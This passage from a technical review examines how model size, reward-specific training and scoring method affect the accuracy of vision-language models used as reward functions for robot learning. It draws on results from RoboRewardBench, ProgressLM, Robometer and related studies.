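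The poses that the robot failed to learn fit this account. With rewards from the largest model, the robot put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never succeeded in crossing its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell these poses from ordinary standing, which looks very similar and is much easier to do. The splits and the lotus position, which the robot did learn, look quite different from standing. They blame a third failure, standing on one leg, on the simulated robot's round feet. The evidence is only suggestive because they did not publish a comparison of the scores for each pose and its closest alternative.

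### Other ways to get a jump

The success threshold could also have produced the jump. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot knelt for at least 50 of its 100 steps. If the robots trained with the four models had knelt for 5, 20, 35 and 60 steps in every attempt, their success rates would have been 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, even though kneeling time grew steadily.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparently sudden gains in language models come from scoring gradual improvement with all-or-nothing metrics. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all five digits are right, the success rate is roughly p⁵. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the success rate rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. They tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3 models on multiplication and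 addition. Accuracy on whole answers rose abruptly with model size, but the number of errors within the same answers fell gradually. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic were right more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the sudden gains that others had identified appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

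Comparing the average number of steps spent kneeling would remove the effect of the pass mark. Rocamonde and colleagues published the rater's counts for each model, and they call the difference between the robots trained with ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 stark, so the pass mark probably exaggerates a real difference rather than creating one. A change in the highest-scoring pose would show up under any metric, because a robot that crouches throughout spends zero steps kneeling.

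Chance is harder to rule out with two training runs per model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result switched from failure to success. Anyone who trained a single model of each size could easily have seen a jump. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues does not cover this case. Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum depth, since networks with only one layer never learned the task.

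Something similar could have happened with the humanoid. If the chance that a run learns to kneel were 5%, 20%, 40% and 90% for the four reward models, a fairly steady rise, two runs per model would give six failures followed by two successes about 17% of the time. The comparison with addition is loose, because the seed there changed the model whose size was being studied, while here it changes only the robot's training. But a robot learning from scratch can get stuck in a crouch even when kneeling scores higher. A wider margin makes this less likely, so gradual changes in the scores could gradually change the chance that a run succeeds.

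The last rival explanation, discussed earlier, is that the training settings happened to suit the largest model's scores.

One test would distinguish the highest-score explanation from chance and poor settings without new training. ViT-H-14 can be used to score videos of the robot that learned to kneel from ViT-bigG-14. If kneeling earns less total reward than the behaviour of the robot trained with ViT-H-14, then kneeling was not the best policy under that reward, and neither more seeds nor better settings would have made the robot kneel reliably. If kneeling earns more, the right behaviour scored higher and training failed to produce it. Perhaps twenty runs per model would then be needed to estimate the odds of success, along with separate tuning for each model to see whether the smaller ones catch up.

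### Accuracy and success on simulated robot arms

Lee and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and policy success with many more reward models. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to give each finished attempt a progress score from 1 to 5, kept copies from several stages of the fine-tuning, and added the untuned model. For each model, they measured the mean absolute error on attempts it had not seen, then trained policies on its scores until learning levelled off. The 0.83 correlation mentioned earlier between accuracy and policy success comes from this comparison.

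The correlation between reward accuracy and policy success is good evidence that a more accurate reward usually trains a better policy. In the real-robot trials, too, the more accurate of two reward models gave better results. But the correlation leaves about 31% of the variation in success unexplained, and because it pools all three tasks, differences between the tasks may account for some of the other 69%.

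The experiment did not compare models of different sizes, and the relation might not hold across them, because two models with the same MAE can make different mistakes. One model might make random errors of one level on a fifth of attempts. Another might be right except on one kind of failure, which makes up one attempt in twenty and gets a 5 when it deserves a 1. Both have an MAE of 0.2. The first model's mistakes largely cancel out over many attempts, but a robot trained with the second is likely to learn the overrated failure if it can repeat it at will. If fine-tuning mainly removes random mistakes while a small model's remaining mistakes are systematic, equal accuracy would not mean equally good policies.

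The starting point of training may also explain why Lee and colleagues saw a fairly regular relation with no single jump. Their robot arms began with a policy that had learned from demonstrations to turn random noise into actions, and reinforcement learning adjusted only the noise. The arms were therefore mostly limited to movements that resembled the demonstrations, while the humanoid learned from scratch and could end up in any pose its joints allowed. When fewer strange behaviours are possible, a moderately accurate reward is less likely to give the highest score to a wrong one.

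The type of score also mattered. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict success or failure instead of progress, policies learned clearly more slowly from its rewards. The simulator's own success labels worked well, so the problem was in learning to predict success, not in yes-or-no rewards being too crude for these tasks. Comparing a small model that predicts progress with a large one that predicts success or failure would therefore mix the effect of model size with that of score type.

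### What theory can guarantee

The bound by Gleave and colleagues, which an earlier section described as too loose to help, depends on how well the test pictures cover what the trained policy does. In full, the true reward lost by training on the wrong function is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ the typical magnitude of the true reward (its root mean square) and K the greatest factor by which a policy visits some transition more often than the collection contains it. In the example with three poses, a robot trained on the small model crouches practically all the time, while 2% of the pictures show crouching, so K is at least 50. The bound comes to more than 1,800, when the robot cannot lose more than 20. A rare rival thus does little to the measured distance and makes the guarantee worthless.

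Better coverage would not fully solve the problem. *STARC* contains a proof that no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance limits the agent's loss as a share of what it could gain or lose. For example, suppose a lamp flashes at random near a robot. The true reward is 10 when the lamp is on and −10 when it is off, plus 1 if the robot kneels. The learned reward treats the lamp the same way but adds the 1 if the robot lies down instead. If half the pictures show kneeling and half lying, and the lamp is on in half of each, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.995 and an EPIC distance of 0.05. But the robot can control only its pose, and the learned reward ranks the two poses in the wrong order.

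Such cases are possible but not typical. The same paper compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, and the EPIC distance had a correlation of 0.778 with the reward lost. A STARC metric, which also removes differences that depend only on chance outcomes like the lamp, reached 0.856. So the EPIC distance predicts the loss fairly well when the errors are random. A VLM's errors probably aren't random, because poses that look alike get similar scores, and the poses most like the goal are the ones that can outscore it.

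Accuracy also doesn't measure how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on reward variance, the variance of the rewards earned by the policy's own current outputs. If all of these outputs earn nearly the same reward, the learning algorithm gets almost no indication of which behaviour to reinforce, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance. Cutting that variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time.

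Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using several reward models with their scores set to a common scale. One artificial model ranked all pairs of answers correctly, but its scores had been squeezed together so that their variance was only 0.11. Another model correctly ranked just 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers and had a variance of 0.63. The policy improved much more slowly with the artificial model than with the less accurate ones. The gain in true reward after one pass through the training data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, and the researchers note that it does not hold in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

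A larger VLM could have this problem because it grades strictly. Suppose a beginner robot fails to open a drawer in every attempt. If a large model correctly gives each attempt a 1, the rewards have no variance and the robot learns nothing. A smaller model that mistakenly gives a 2 whenever the gripper touches the handle is less accurate, but its rewards train the robot to reach for the handle. Once the robot sometimes succeeds, the large model's rewards may well become more useful for training. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model can depend on the initial policy, and it did in their experiments with publicly available reward models. The best size of VLM might therefore depend on the robot's initial skill.

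Slow learning can also produce a jump. If the humanoid needed 40, 25, 12 and 8 million steps to learn kneeling from the four CLIP models, a limit of 10 million steps would again give three failures and one success. Whether this happened is unknown, though longer runs would show it. The theorems do not settle the question because they cover language models trained by policy gradient, and the humanoid was trained by a different method. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. In the language experiments, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models, and it could eventually fall as the policy exploited their errors.

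### From a better score to a better policy

A larger model's higher accuracy is a reason to expect better policies on average across many tasks. Each task may have its own model size at which the goal's score passes that of its best rival, and averaging many such jumps gives a smooth curve. This may be why Baumli and colleagues, who tested many household goals together, found that agents improved along with accuracy. On a single task, the same gain in accuracy might leave the policy unchanged or turn failure into success. The policy could even get worse if the larger model is more accurate on common pictures but overrates one rare pose that the smaller model scored correctly.

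An engineer choosing between two models for one task would learn more from the outcomes that compete with the goal for the highest score than from a more precise correlation. The engineer can train a policy with each model, collect pictures of what the robots end up doing, and check whether both models score the goal above all of them. If the small model fails this check by 0.02, a larger model may fix the problem, but a more realistic scene or a better camera angle may also be enough.

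## Model size and reward error in generative models

The 2023 trend holds only partly for generative VLMs. The smallest models make much larger errors than models with around 8 billion parameters. Above that size, results vary by model family and benchmark, and in several pairs the larger model is no better or is worse.

### What RoboRewardBench measures

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues released RoboRewardBench, a collection of 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robots. Each video has an instruction and a score from 1 to 5 for how the attempt ended. A 2 means a small, insufficient change towards the goal, a 3 means good progress that violates a major requirement or more than one requirement, and a 4 means only one minor requirement is missing. Lee and colleagues gave the videos and instructions to 22 VLMs, had them score each attempt, and computed the MAE.

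A thousand of the videos come from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies and rate each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these ratings to the 1-to-5 scale. The other 1,831 videos come from 22 collections in Open X-Embodiment, an archive of robot recordings. The original recordings were all successful demonstrations, so they had to create the failures themselves. In some cases they changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. In other cases they cut the video short before the robot had finished. One person then checked every test example and discarded those in which the video did not justify the score.

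The overall MAE is an average over the 23 collections, weighted equally. RoboArena supplies 35% of the videos but accounts for only 4% of the average, the same as a collection of 19 videos of a wheelchair-mounted arm. The RoboArena figure is therefore worth reporting in a separate column.

### Error by model family

| Family | Model | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |
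| | 7B | 1.172 | 1.035 |
| | 32B | 1.137 | 1.064 |
| | 72B | 0.991 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| | 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| | 30B | 0.903 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | nano | 1.295 | 1.290 |
| | mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| | full | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite | 0.990 | 1.136 |
| | Flash | 0.943 | 1.190 |
| | Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |

Increasing model size reduces error most among the smaller models. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowers the overall MAE by 0.435, while the tenfold increase from 7 to 72 billion lowers it by only 0.181. That is about 0.36 per doubling in the first step and 0.05 in the second.

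Part of the early gain only brings the models up to the accuracy of a constant guess. Lee and colleagues do not publish how often each score occurs in the test set, but they designed their method to produce a balanced range of outcomes. If all five scores are equally common, the best constant guess has an MAE of 1.2, as calculated earlier. If successes make up a larger share, up to half, and the other four scores are equally common, its MAE is between 1.2 and 1.33. On the steepest part of the curve, Qwen2.5-VL 3B does worse than the best constant guess, GPT-5 nano does about as well, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B do only slightly better.

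Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the error on a single video has a standard deviation of about one level, the difference between two models' overall MAEs has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The difference between Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B is about that size, and the larger model does better in 12 collections and worse in 11. The two differences between successive Gemini 2.5 models are not much bigger, although the 0.088 difference between Flash-Lite and Pro is probably real.

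The apparent reversal between Qwen3-VL 8B and 30B is harder to interpret. The overall difference of 0.011 could easily be due to chance, but the 8B model is better in 15 of the 23 collections, the 30B model is better in seven, and they tie in one. If every video had equal weight, the 8B model would lead by about 0.07. However, the 8B model may be the larger one in the relevant sense. Lee and colleagues list only the 30B model's total size, but the Qwen3-VL model that Alibaba released at that size (30B-A3B) is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, while the 8B model uses all 8 billion. By active parameters, the 30B model is the smallest of the three, yet it still clearly beats the 4B model. This family therefore cannot show that the benefit of size ends at 8 billion parameters.

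Total parameters seem to matter as well as active ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick both activate 17 billion parameters per token, but Scout has about 109 billion in total and Maverick about 400 billion. Scout's MAE was 1.485 and Maverick's was 1.271. Maverick was still less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so size is a poor predictor of accuracy when the models come from different companies.

The generation of a model can matter more than its size. Qwen3-VL 8B had a lower error than Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which has nine times as many parameters, and Qwen3-VL 4B beat Qwen2.5-VL 32B. But newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had MAEs of 0.901 and 0.887, compared with 0.811 for GPT-5.

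### Did the labels favour GPT-5 mini?

In the clearest reversal in the table, GPT-5 mini beat the full GPT-5 by 0.120. It did better in 16 of the 23 collections, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5 mini also helped to make the test. Lee and colleagues used it to describe the original videos and to plan instructions that would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another model wrote the instructions, GPT-5 mini checked the results, and Lee and colleagues kept only the examples it accepted.

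Such a filter can make one of two equally accurate judges look better. Suppose two judges each independently misjudge 20 of 100 videos, and someone discards the 20 that the first got wrong. If the first judge repeats its verdicts on the remaining 80, it makes no mistakes, while the second still misjudges about 16.

The real effect must be much weaker, because GPT-5 mini still had an MAE of 0.683 on the Open X-Embodiment collections. As a checker, it only had to decide whether a proposed score was correct, while in the test it had to produce one. It could therefore accept a 3 that it would not have given itself. But the human check does not fully remove the problem. The human checker saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's written reasons next to the video, and may have accepted doubtful examples because the reasons sounded convincing.

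Because people set RoboArena's scores, it partly tests whether GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-5 came mainly from the filter. If the filter were the main cause, the lead should be smaller there, but it was 0.166, compared with 0.118 in the other collections. It is unclear, however, whether the RoboArena videos were filtered. Lee and colleagues write in the main text that the filter checked videos with changed instructions or early endings, but in the appendix they write that GPT-5 mini verified each example. Even if the RoboArena videos were filtered, GPT-5 mini could only have influenced which ones stayed in the test, not their scores.

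Most of the lead is therefore probably real, at least for this task and prompt. It is weak evidence about the effect of size in general, because the sizes of the two models are unknown.

### Progress relative to a demonstration

Model size appears more helpful on a benchmark whose labels come from a different source. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each model a complete demonstration of a task, either as key frames or as written steps, with the percentage of progress at each step. They then showed it a single picture from the middle of the task and asked what percentage had been completed. The correct answer is interpolated between the percentages for the steps before and after the picture. The benchmark contains 3,325 such pictures from 240 recordings of human-controlled robots.

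| Family | Model | Normalized error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 39.0 | 0.20 |
| | 7B | 36.5 | 0.27 |
| | 32B | 40.8 | 0.36 |
| | 72B | 32.9 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B | 61.9 | undefined |
| | 4B | 33.4 | 0.48 |
| | 8B | 29.4 | 0.51 |
| | 32B | 22.6 | 0.66 |
| Intern3.5-VL | 4B | 40.4 | 0.12 |
| | 14B | 52.3 | −0.06 |
| | 38B | 30.8 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | mini | 20.9 | 0.71 |
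| | full | 21.3 | 0.73 |

The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the pictures in each recording with their true order. Both columns give equal weight to demonstrations in pictures and in text.

In the Qwen3-VL family, the error falls with every increase in size, and it falls more from 8 to 32 billion parameters than from 4 to 8 billion. The conventional 32B model uses all its parameters for every token, which makes it more plausible that the plateau on RoboRewardBench is related to the 30B model's design. However, the tasks differ. Here the model can compare the picture with a demonstration, and all the pictures come from demonstrations, so no model can lose points by mistaking a failure for a success.

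GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are practically tied, although GPT-5 mini did better on RoboRewardBench. In the Intern family, the 14B model is worse than the 4B one by both measures. The 38B model looks much better, but it wrongly declined to answer about 40% of the questions.

Qwen2.5-VL 32B is again an exception, with a larger error than the 3B model. The cause seems to be a change of viewpoint. When the demonstration and the picture came from the same camera angle, the errors of the four Qwen2.5-VL models, from smallest to largest, fell steadily: 29.2, 27.3, 21.4 and 16.8. When the angles differed, the errors were 33.4, 36.5, 45.7 and 30.9. Larger models in this family are therefore better at finding a similar picture in the demonstration, but not reliably better at recognizing the same situation from another angle. An engineer who can film the demonstration with the robot's own camera would gain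 more from a larger model than the averages suggest.

The benefit of size also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prompted models to first find the closest step in the demonstration and then judge whether the picture shows a moment before or after it. This lowered the error of Qwen2.5-VL 72B by 7.5 points and raised that of the 7B model by 6.8, which widened the gap between them from 3.6 points to 17.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such reasoning mainly helps large models. Their other results fit this less well, since the same prompt slightly helped Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, did not change the error of the 32B model, and made Intern3.5-VL 38B much worse.

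Without a demonstration to compare with, larger models may judge progress no better than smaller ones. *Robo2Process* (2026) includes a question about whether the robot in a short clip is early, midway or late in a single small step, such as an insertion. Guessing gives 33.3%. Qwen3-VL scored 32.7% with 8 billion parameters and 32.4% with 32 billion. Between 8 and 38 billion parameters, one generation of InternVL went from 34.1% to 34.4% and another from 34.3% to 34.1%.

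Larger size did help Qwen3-VL judge details that were easier to see. Its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 53.5% on whether the robot had made contact, and from 30.1% to 50.7% on the direction of movement. The InternVL models improved little or not at all on contact.

The larger model in each of the three pairs was worse at predicting whether an attempt would eventually succeed, with accuracies of 50% to 56% compared with 61% to 62% for the smaller models. The smaller models' higher scores may not mean they were better at prediction. Both 8B InternVL models scored exactly 61.9%, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question and that answer was right 61.9% of the time.

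### Models of late 2026

*FLORA* (October 2026) reports RoboRewardBench results for more recent models. It also reports their rank agreement on RobometerBench, another collection of robot videos, measured by Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of attempts that a model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.82 means the model puts 91% of pairs in the right order.

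| Off-the-shelf model | RoboRewardBench MAE | Rank agreement on RobometerBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.823 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.635 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.779 | 0.593 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.642 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.848 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.871 | 0.488 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.631 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.966 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.996 | 0.572 |

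GPT-6 Astra has a much lower error than GPT-5 mini, which had the best off-the-shelf result in January at 0.691. It also beats RoboReward 8B, a model with reward-specific training that led the original ranking at 0.665. Flora-Rewarder, which also has reward-specific training, has the lowest error in the paper at 0.400.

In the table's only pair of open models from the same generation, the larger model, Qwen3.5 397B, is slightly worse than the 27B model by both measures. Like Qwen3-VL 30B, Qwen3.5 397B activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token. It activates about 17 billion, which is fewer than the 27B model does if that model uses all of its parameters. Among the closed models, Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's higher tier, beats Claude Sonnet 5 by both measures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna have the same MAE, but Sol ranks attempts better. If Sol is the larger model, MAE alone would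 not show the benefit of its size.

Differences between results from separate papers have to be large to be meaningful, so a ranking that combines several papers would mean little. *Robo2Process* lists RoboArena errors of 1.089 and 0.996 for the 4B and 8B RoboReward models, for which Lee and colleagues had reported 0.806 and 0.768. These gaps of 0.23 and more exceed most of the differences between model sizes. *D&A* (2026) uses a method that separates describing the video from scoring it, and reports an MAE of 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra, which is worse than the 0.554 in *FLORA*. It also lists GPT-5.5 at 0.66, or 0.63 with the highest reasoning setting, much lower than the errors of the newer GPT-5.6 models in *FLORA*. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Qwen 3.6 35B has an initial MAE of 1.11, worse than Qwen3-VL 8B in the original comparison, and a different scoring method reduces it to 0.72. The progress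 since January is probably real for GPT-6 Astra, because its lead within a single paper is large.

Some of the progress may also come from training on similar data. *D&A* reports that its method improved other models on a different reward benchmark, RBM-EVAL-OOD, but did not improve Gemini 4 Argon. It hypothesizes that Google had trained Gemini 4 Argon on that benchmark's data, since Google advertises the model as a value function. RoboRewardBench has been public since January 2026, so other models could have been trained on its data too. Even if no test questions leaked, a general model trained on many scored robot videos is not off-the-shelf in the way the 2023 models were.

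Liang, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) give the most informative recent comparison of tiers in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They collected 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, so the failures arose naturally. They tested three Claude models of the same generation with the same prompts and reasoning effort. When the models scored all frames of a video in order, the rank agreement between their final scores and the true outcomes was 0.332 for Haiku 5.5, 0.559 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.646 for Opus 5.5. If the tiers follow size, as seems likely, the trend of 2023 is still visible in late 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest agreement, at 0.695. It gave its highest score to the most complete attempt in 85% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice.

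Liang and colleagues also checked whether the scores rise and fall at the right moments. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, weighting rises and falls equally. It was 0.404 for Haiku, 0.514 for Sonnet and 0.624 for Opus, but Opus detected only 24% of the moments when the robot lost progress. When the models instead compared two neighbouring frames at a time, the differences between tiers were smaller (0.509, 0.553 and 0.603), and Opus detected 33% of the losses.

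Liang and colleagues nevertheless write that "scale alone does not close the gaps", because the larger model in a series scores about the same as the smaller one. In the pairs they rely on, the difference in macro-F1 between the larger and smaller model ranges from −0.007 to +0.027. These models all have reward-specific training and between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about much larger models or general-purpose ones. The Claude models gained 0.09 or 0.22 from the lowest tier to the highest, depending on the prompt. Reward-specific training may have already taught the small models much of what off-the-shelf models gain from scale, or the step to 8 billion parameters may have been too small to show a difference.

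## Reward-specific training and score extraction as rivals to size

Some researchers have made a small VLM more accurate than one many times its size by training it on scored attempts. Others have done so by leaving the model unchanged and reading the score from it in a different way. If the models in a size comparison also differ in training data or scoring method, an improvement may therefore be wrongly attributed to size.

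### Training on relabelled and shortened videos

A reward model needs failures as well as successes in its training data. Lee and colleagues therefore built their training set with the same procedure as RoboRewardBench, turning videos of successes into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. This reverses hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique that turns a failed attempt into a success by treating whatever the robot achieved as the goal.

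With the original successes and the human ratings from RoboArena, this gave them 45,072 scored videos, none of which shared a task description with the test set. They fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on these videos to produce RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B.

| Model | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
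| RoboReward 4B without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| RoboReward 4B without any added failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |

Training lowered the overall error by 0.187 for the smaller model and 0.227 for the larger one. Doubling the size of the untrained model lowered it by only 0.140, so RoboReward 4B is more accurate than the untrained 8B model. Because Lee and colleagues kept the image-processing part of the network fixed during training, the trained models have only learned to make better use of the same visual features.

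The choice of training data mattered even more than whether the model was trained. Without the added failures, the 4B model's error was 1.450, much worse than with no training. In that version of the training set, every video from Open X-Embodiment had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give such videos a 5 whatever the instruction. Its average error on the test collections other than RoboArena works out at 1.48. Always answering 5 would give an error of 1.25 if half the videos scored 5 and the rest were spread evenly over the other four scores, and 2 if all five scores were equally common.

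On RoboArena, where the failures arose naturally, the three training sets gave almost the same error. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model learns to judge that one type of robot from the RoboArena videos and many others from the added failures. This is plausible, but part of the gain may come from recognizing how the artificial failures were made. Outside RoboArena, the test failures come from the same relabelling and shortening as the training failures, so a model could learn signs of this procedure, such as a video that ends while the arm is still moving. Training cut the 8B model's overall error by 25% but its RoboArena error by only 9%, as one would expect if some of the improvement were specific to artificial failures.

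### The trained model on a real robot arm

Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward 8B to train a real robot arm on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling open a drawer. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations, which succeeded in 5% of monkey trials and 10% of drawer trials. After 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning (at least 86 attempts of up to 70 steps each), the success rates were 50% and 80% with rewards from RoboReward 8B. They were 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, and 75% and 90% with rewards from a person.

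Each percentage is based on 20 trials, so a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 70%. RoboReward's lead over the Gemini model on the monkey task, 10 successes to 2, is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on the drawer task, 16 to 9, is borderline. Human rewards led to five more successes than RoboReward on one task and two more on the other, differences that could easily be due to chance. The trials measure how reliably a finished policy works, not how much results would vary between training runs.

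This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the size of the Gemini model is unknown and both models were trained on robot data. Qwen3-VL 8B without reward-specific training would have made a better comparison, because it is the same size as RoboReward 8B and about as accurate on the benchmark as the Gemini model (0.892 against 0.906). Lee and colleagues did not use it to train the arm.

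### Training on comparisons

Some failures have no obvious progress score. If a robot lifts a cup, carries it halfway to the shelf and drops it, people may disagree about whether the attempt deserves 50% or nothing, but they will agree that it was worse than one that put the cup on the shelf. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to train a reward model of the same name on more than a million videos of people and 21 types of robots, including many failures without a score.

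Robometer is based on Qwen3-VL-4B. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. After each frame of the first video, the developers insert a special token, and a small added network turns the model's internal state at that point into an estimate of progress. The model has access only to the frames up to that point, so it can also score an attempt that is still under way. Another special token follows both videos, and from the internal state there, a different small network predicts which attempt carried out the instruction better. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

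L = L(progress) + L(preference) + L(success)

The preference loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the better video. The loss is 0.11 when the model confidently picks the better video (p = 0.9), 0.69 when it is undecided (p = 0.5) and 2.30 when it confidently picks the worse one (p = 0.1). Some pairs consist of a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Others pair a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. Once trained, the model needs only one video to give a reward.

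Liang and colleagues tested versions of Robometer on videos from scenes that were new to it. With progress labels alone, its rank agreement with the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts (Kendall's τ) was 0.31. It rose to 0.54 when they added comparisons and to 0.64 when they also added the failed attempts. VOC would not have revealed this improvement, because it covers only successful videos and stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

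Robometer's ablations do not compare VLM sizes. The closest ablation replaces the VLM with a 500-million-parameter network, whose rank agreement was 0.01. But that network also lacked the VLM's general training on images and text, so its failure cannot be attributed to size.

When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer only on RoboReward's data, its MAE on RoboRewardBench was 0.75, compared with 0.845 for RoboReward 4B. Both models use the same 4B network and the same scored videos, so changing the training method reduced the error about half as much as moving from RoboReward 4B to RoboReward 8B.

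### What size adds when the training data stay the same

With identical training data, RoboReward 8B has an overall error 0.180 lower than RoboReward 4B, so size still mattered on this benchmark after training. On RoboArena, however, the gap between the two sizes shrank from 0.082 before training to 0.038 after, which could easily be chance with 1,000 videos.

The gap between the 4B and 8B RoboReward models disappeared on unfamiliar robots and scenes. In Liang and colleagues' tests for the Robometer paper, both models had a VOC of 0.88, and their rank agreement was 0.50 and 0.47 respectively. Across six collections, the smaller model ranked attempts better in three and the larger one in two, with one tie. Liang and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models on RoboRewardBench to the way the benchmark grades, since it uses a five-level scale and scores only how an attempt ended. But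 their test may have hidden an advantage, because they applied RoboReward to one frame at a time and it had learned to score whole videos. The larger model seems to have learned the benchmark's grading scheme more precisely, but there is no good evidence that it judges unfamiliar robots better.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B to estimate progress relative to a demonstration, and called the result ProgressLM-3B. They first trained it on 25,000 written examples of reasoning that starts from the closest step in the demonstration, the same reasoning they had tried as a prompt. They then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 more examples, rewarding the model for finding the right step and giving an accurate percentage. On benchmark tasks that were new to the model, training cut its normalized error from 39.0 to 17.5, below the 32.9 of the 72B model without this training and the 21.3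 of GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the 7B model, but were able to run only one pass of reinforcement learning. With demonstrations in pictures, its error was 13.4, compared with 13.8 for the 3B model, but its rank correlation was lower (0.86 against 0.90). With demonstrations in text, it was clearly worse, with an error of 26.6 against 21.2. It beat a 3B model given only the first stage of training, which had errors of 19.0 with pictures and 29.1 with text. More than doubling the size did not make up for the shorter training. Whether the 7B model would have overtaken the 3B one with the same amount of training is unknown.

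The cleanest comparison of sizes comes from outside robotics. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to score computer-generated videos. Makers of video generators use such models much as roboticists use robot rewards. People marked each video as a pass or a fail. One set of models learned to judge whether the people, objects and motion looked physically right, and another whether the video matched its prompt. Lian and colleagues trained three sizes of one VLM, InternVL3, on the same data with the same method. They then measured how often a passing video scored higher than a failing one, and the average gap between their scores, called the margin. The table gives the results for videos from unfamiliar generators.

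| Parameters | Physical quality: accuracy | Margin | Match with prompt: accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.65% | 2.95 | 58.45% | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | 81.43% | 5.51 | 63.46% | 0.92 |
| 14 billion | 81.71% | 5.19 | 65.29% | 0.71 |

On videos from the familiar generator, accuracy rose by only 2.2 and 1.5 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters and hardly changed after that. Size therefore helped mainly with unfamiliar material, the opposite of what happened with RoboReward.

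Lian and colleagues see diminishing returns above 8 billion parameters. They suspect that the 14B model had too little data for its size and overfitted, because its margins on unfamiliar videos were smaller. This fits the results for physical quality. But going from 1 to 8 billion parameters doubles the model's size three times, while going from 8 to 14 billion is less than one doubling. Measured per doubling, returns did not diminish for the match with the prompt, which is closer to what a robot reward has to measure. Accuracy on that measure rose by about 1.7 points per doubling from 1 to 8 billion and 1.8 points per doubling from 8 to 14 billion.

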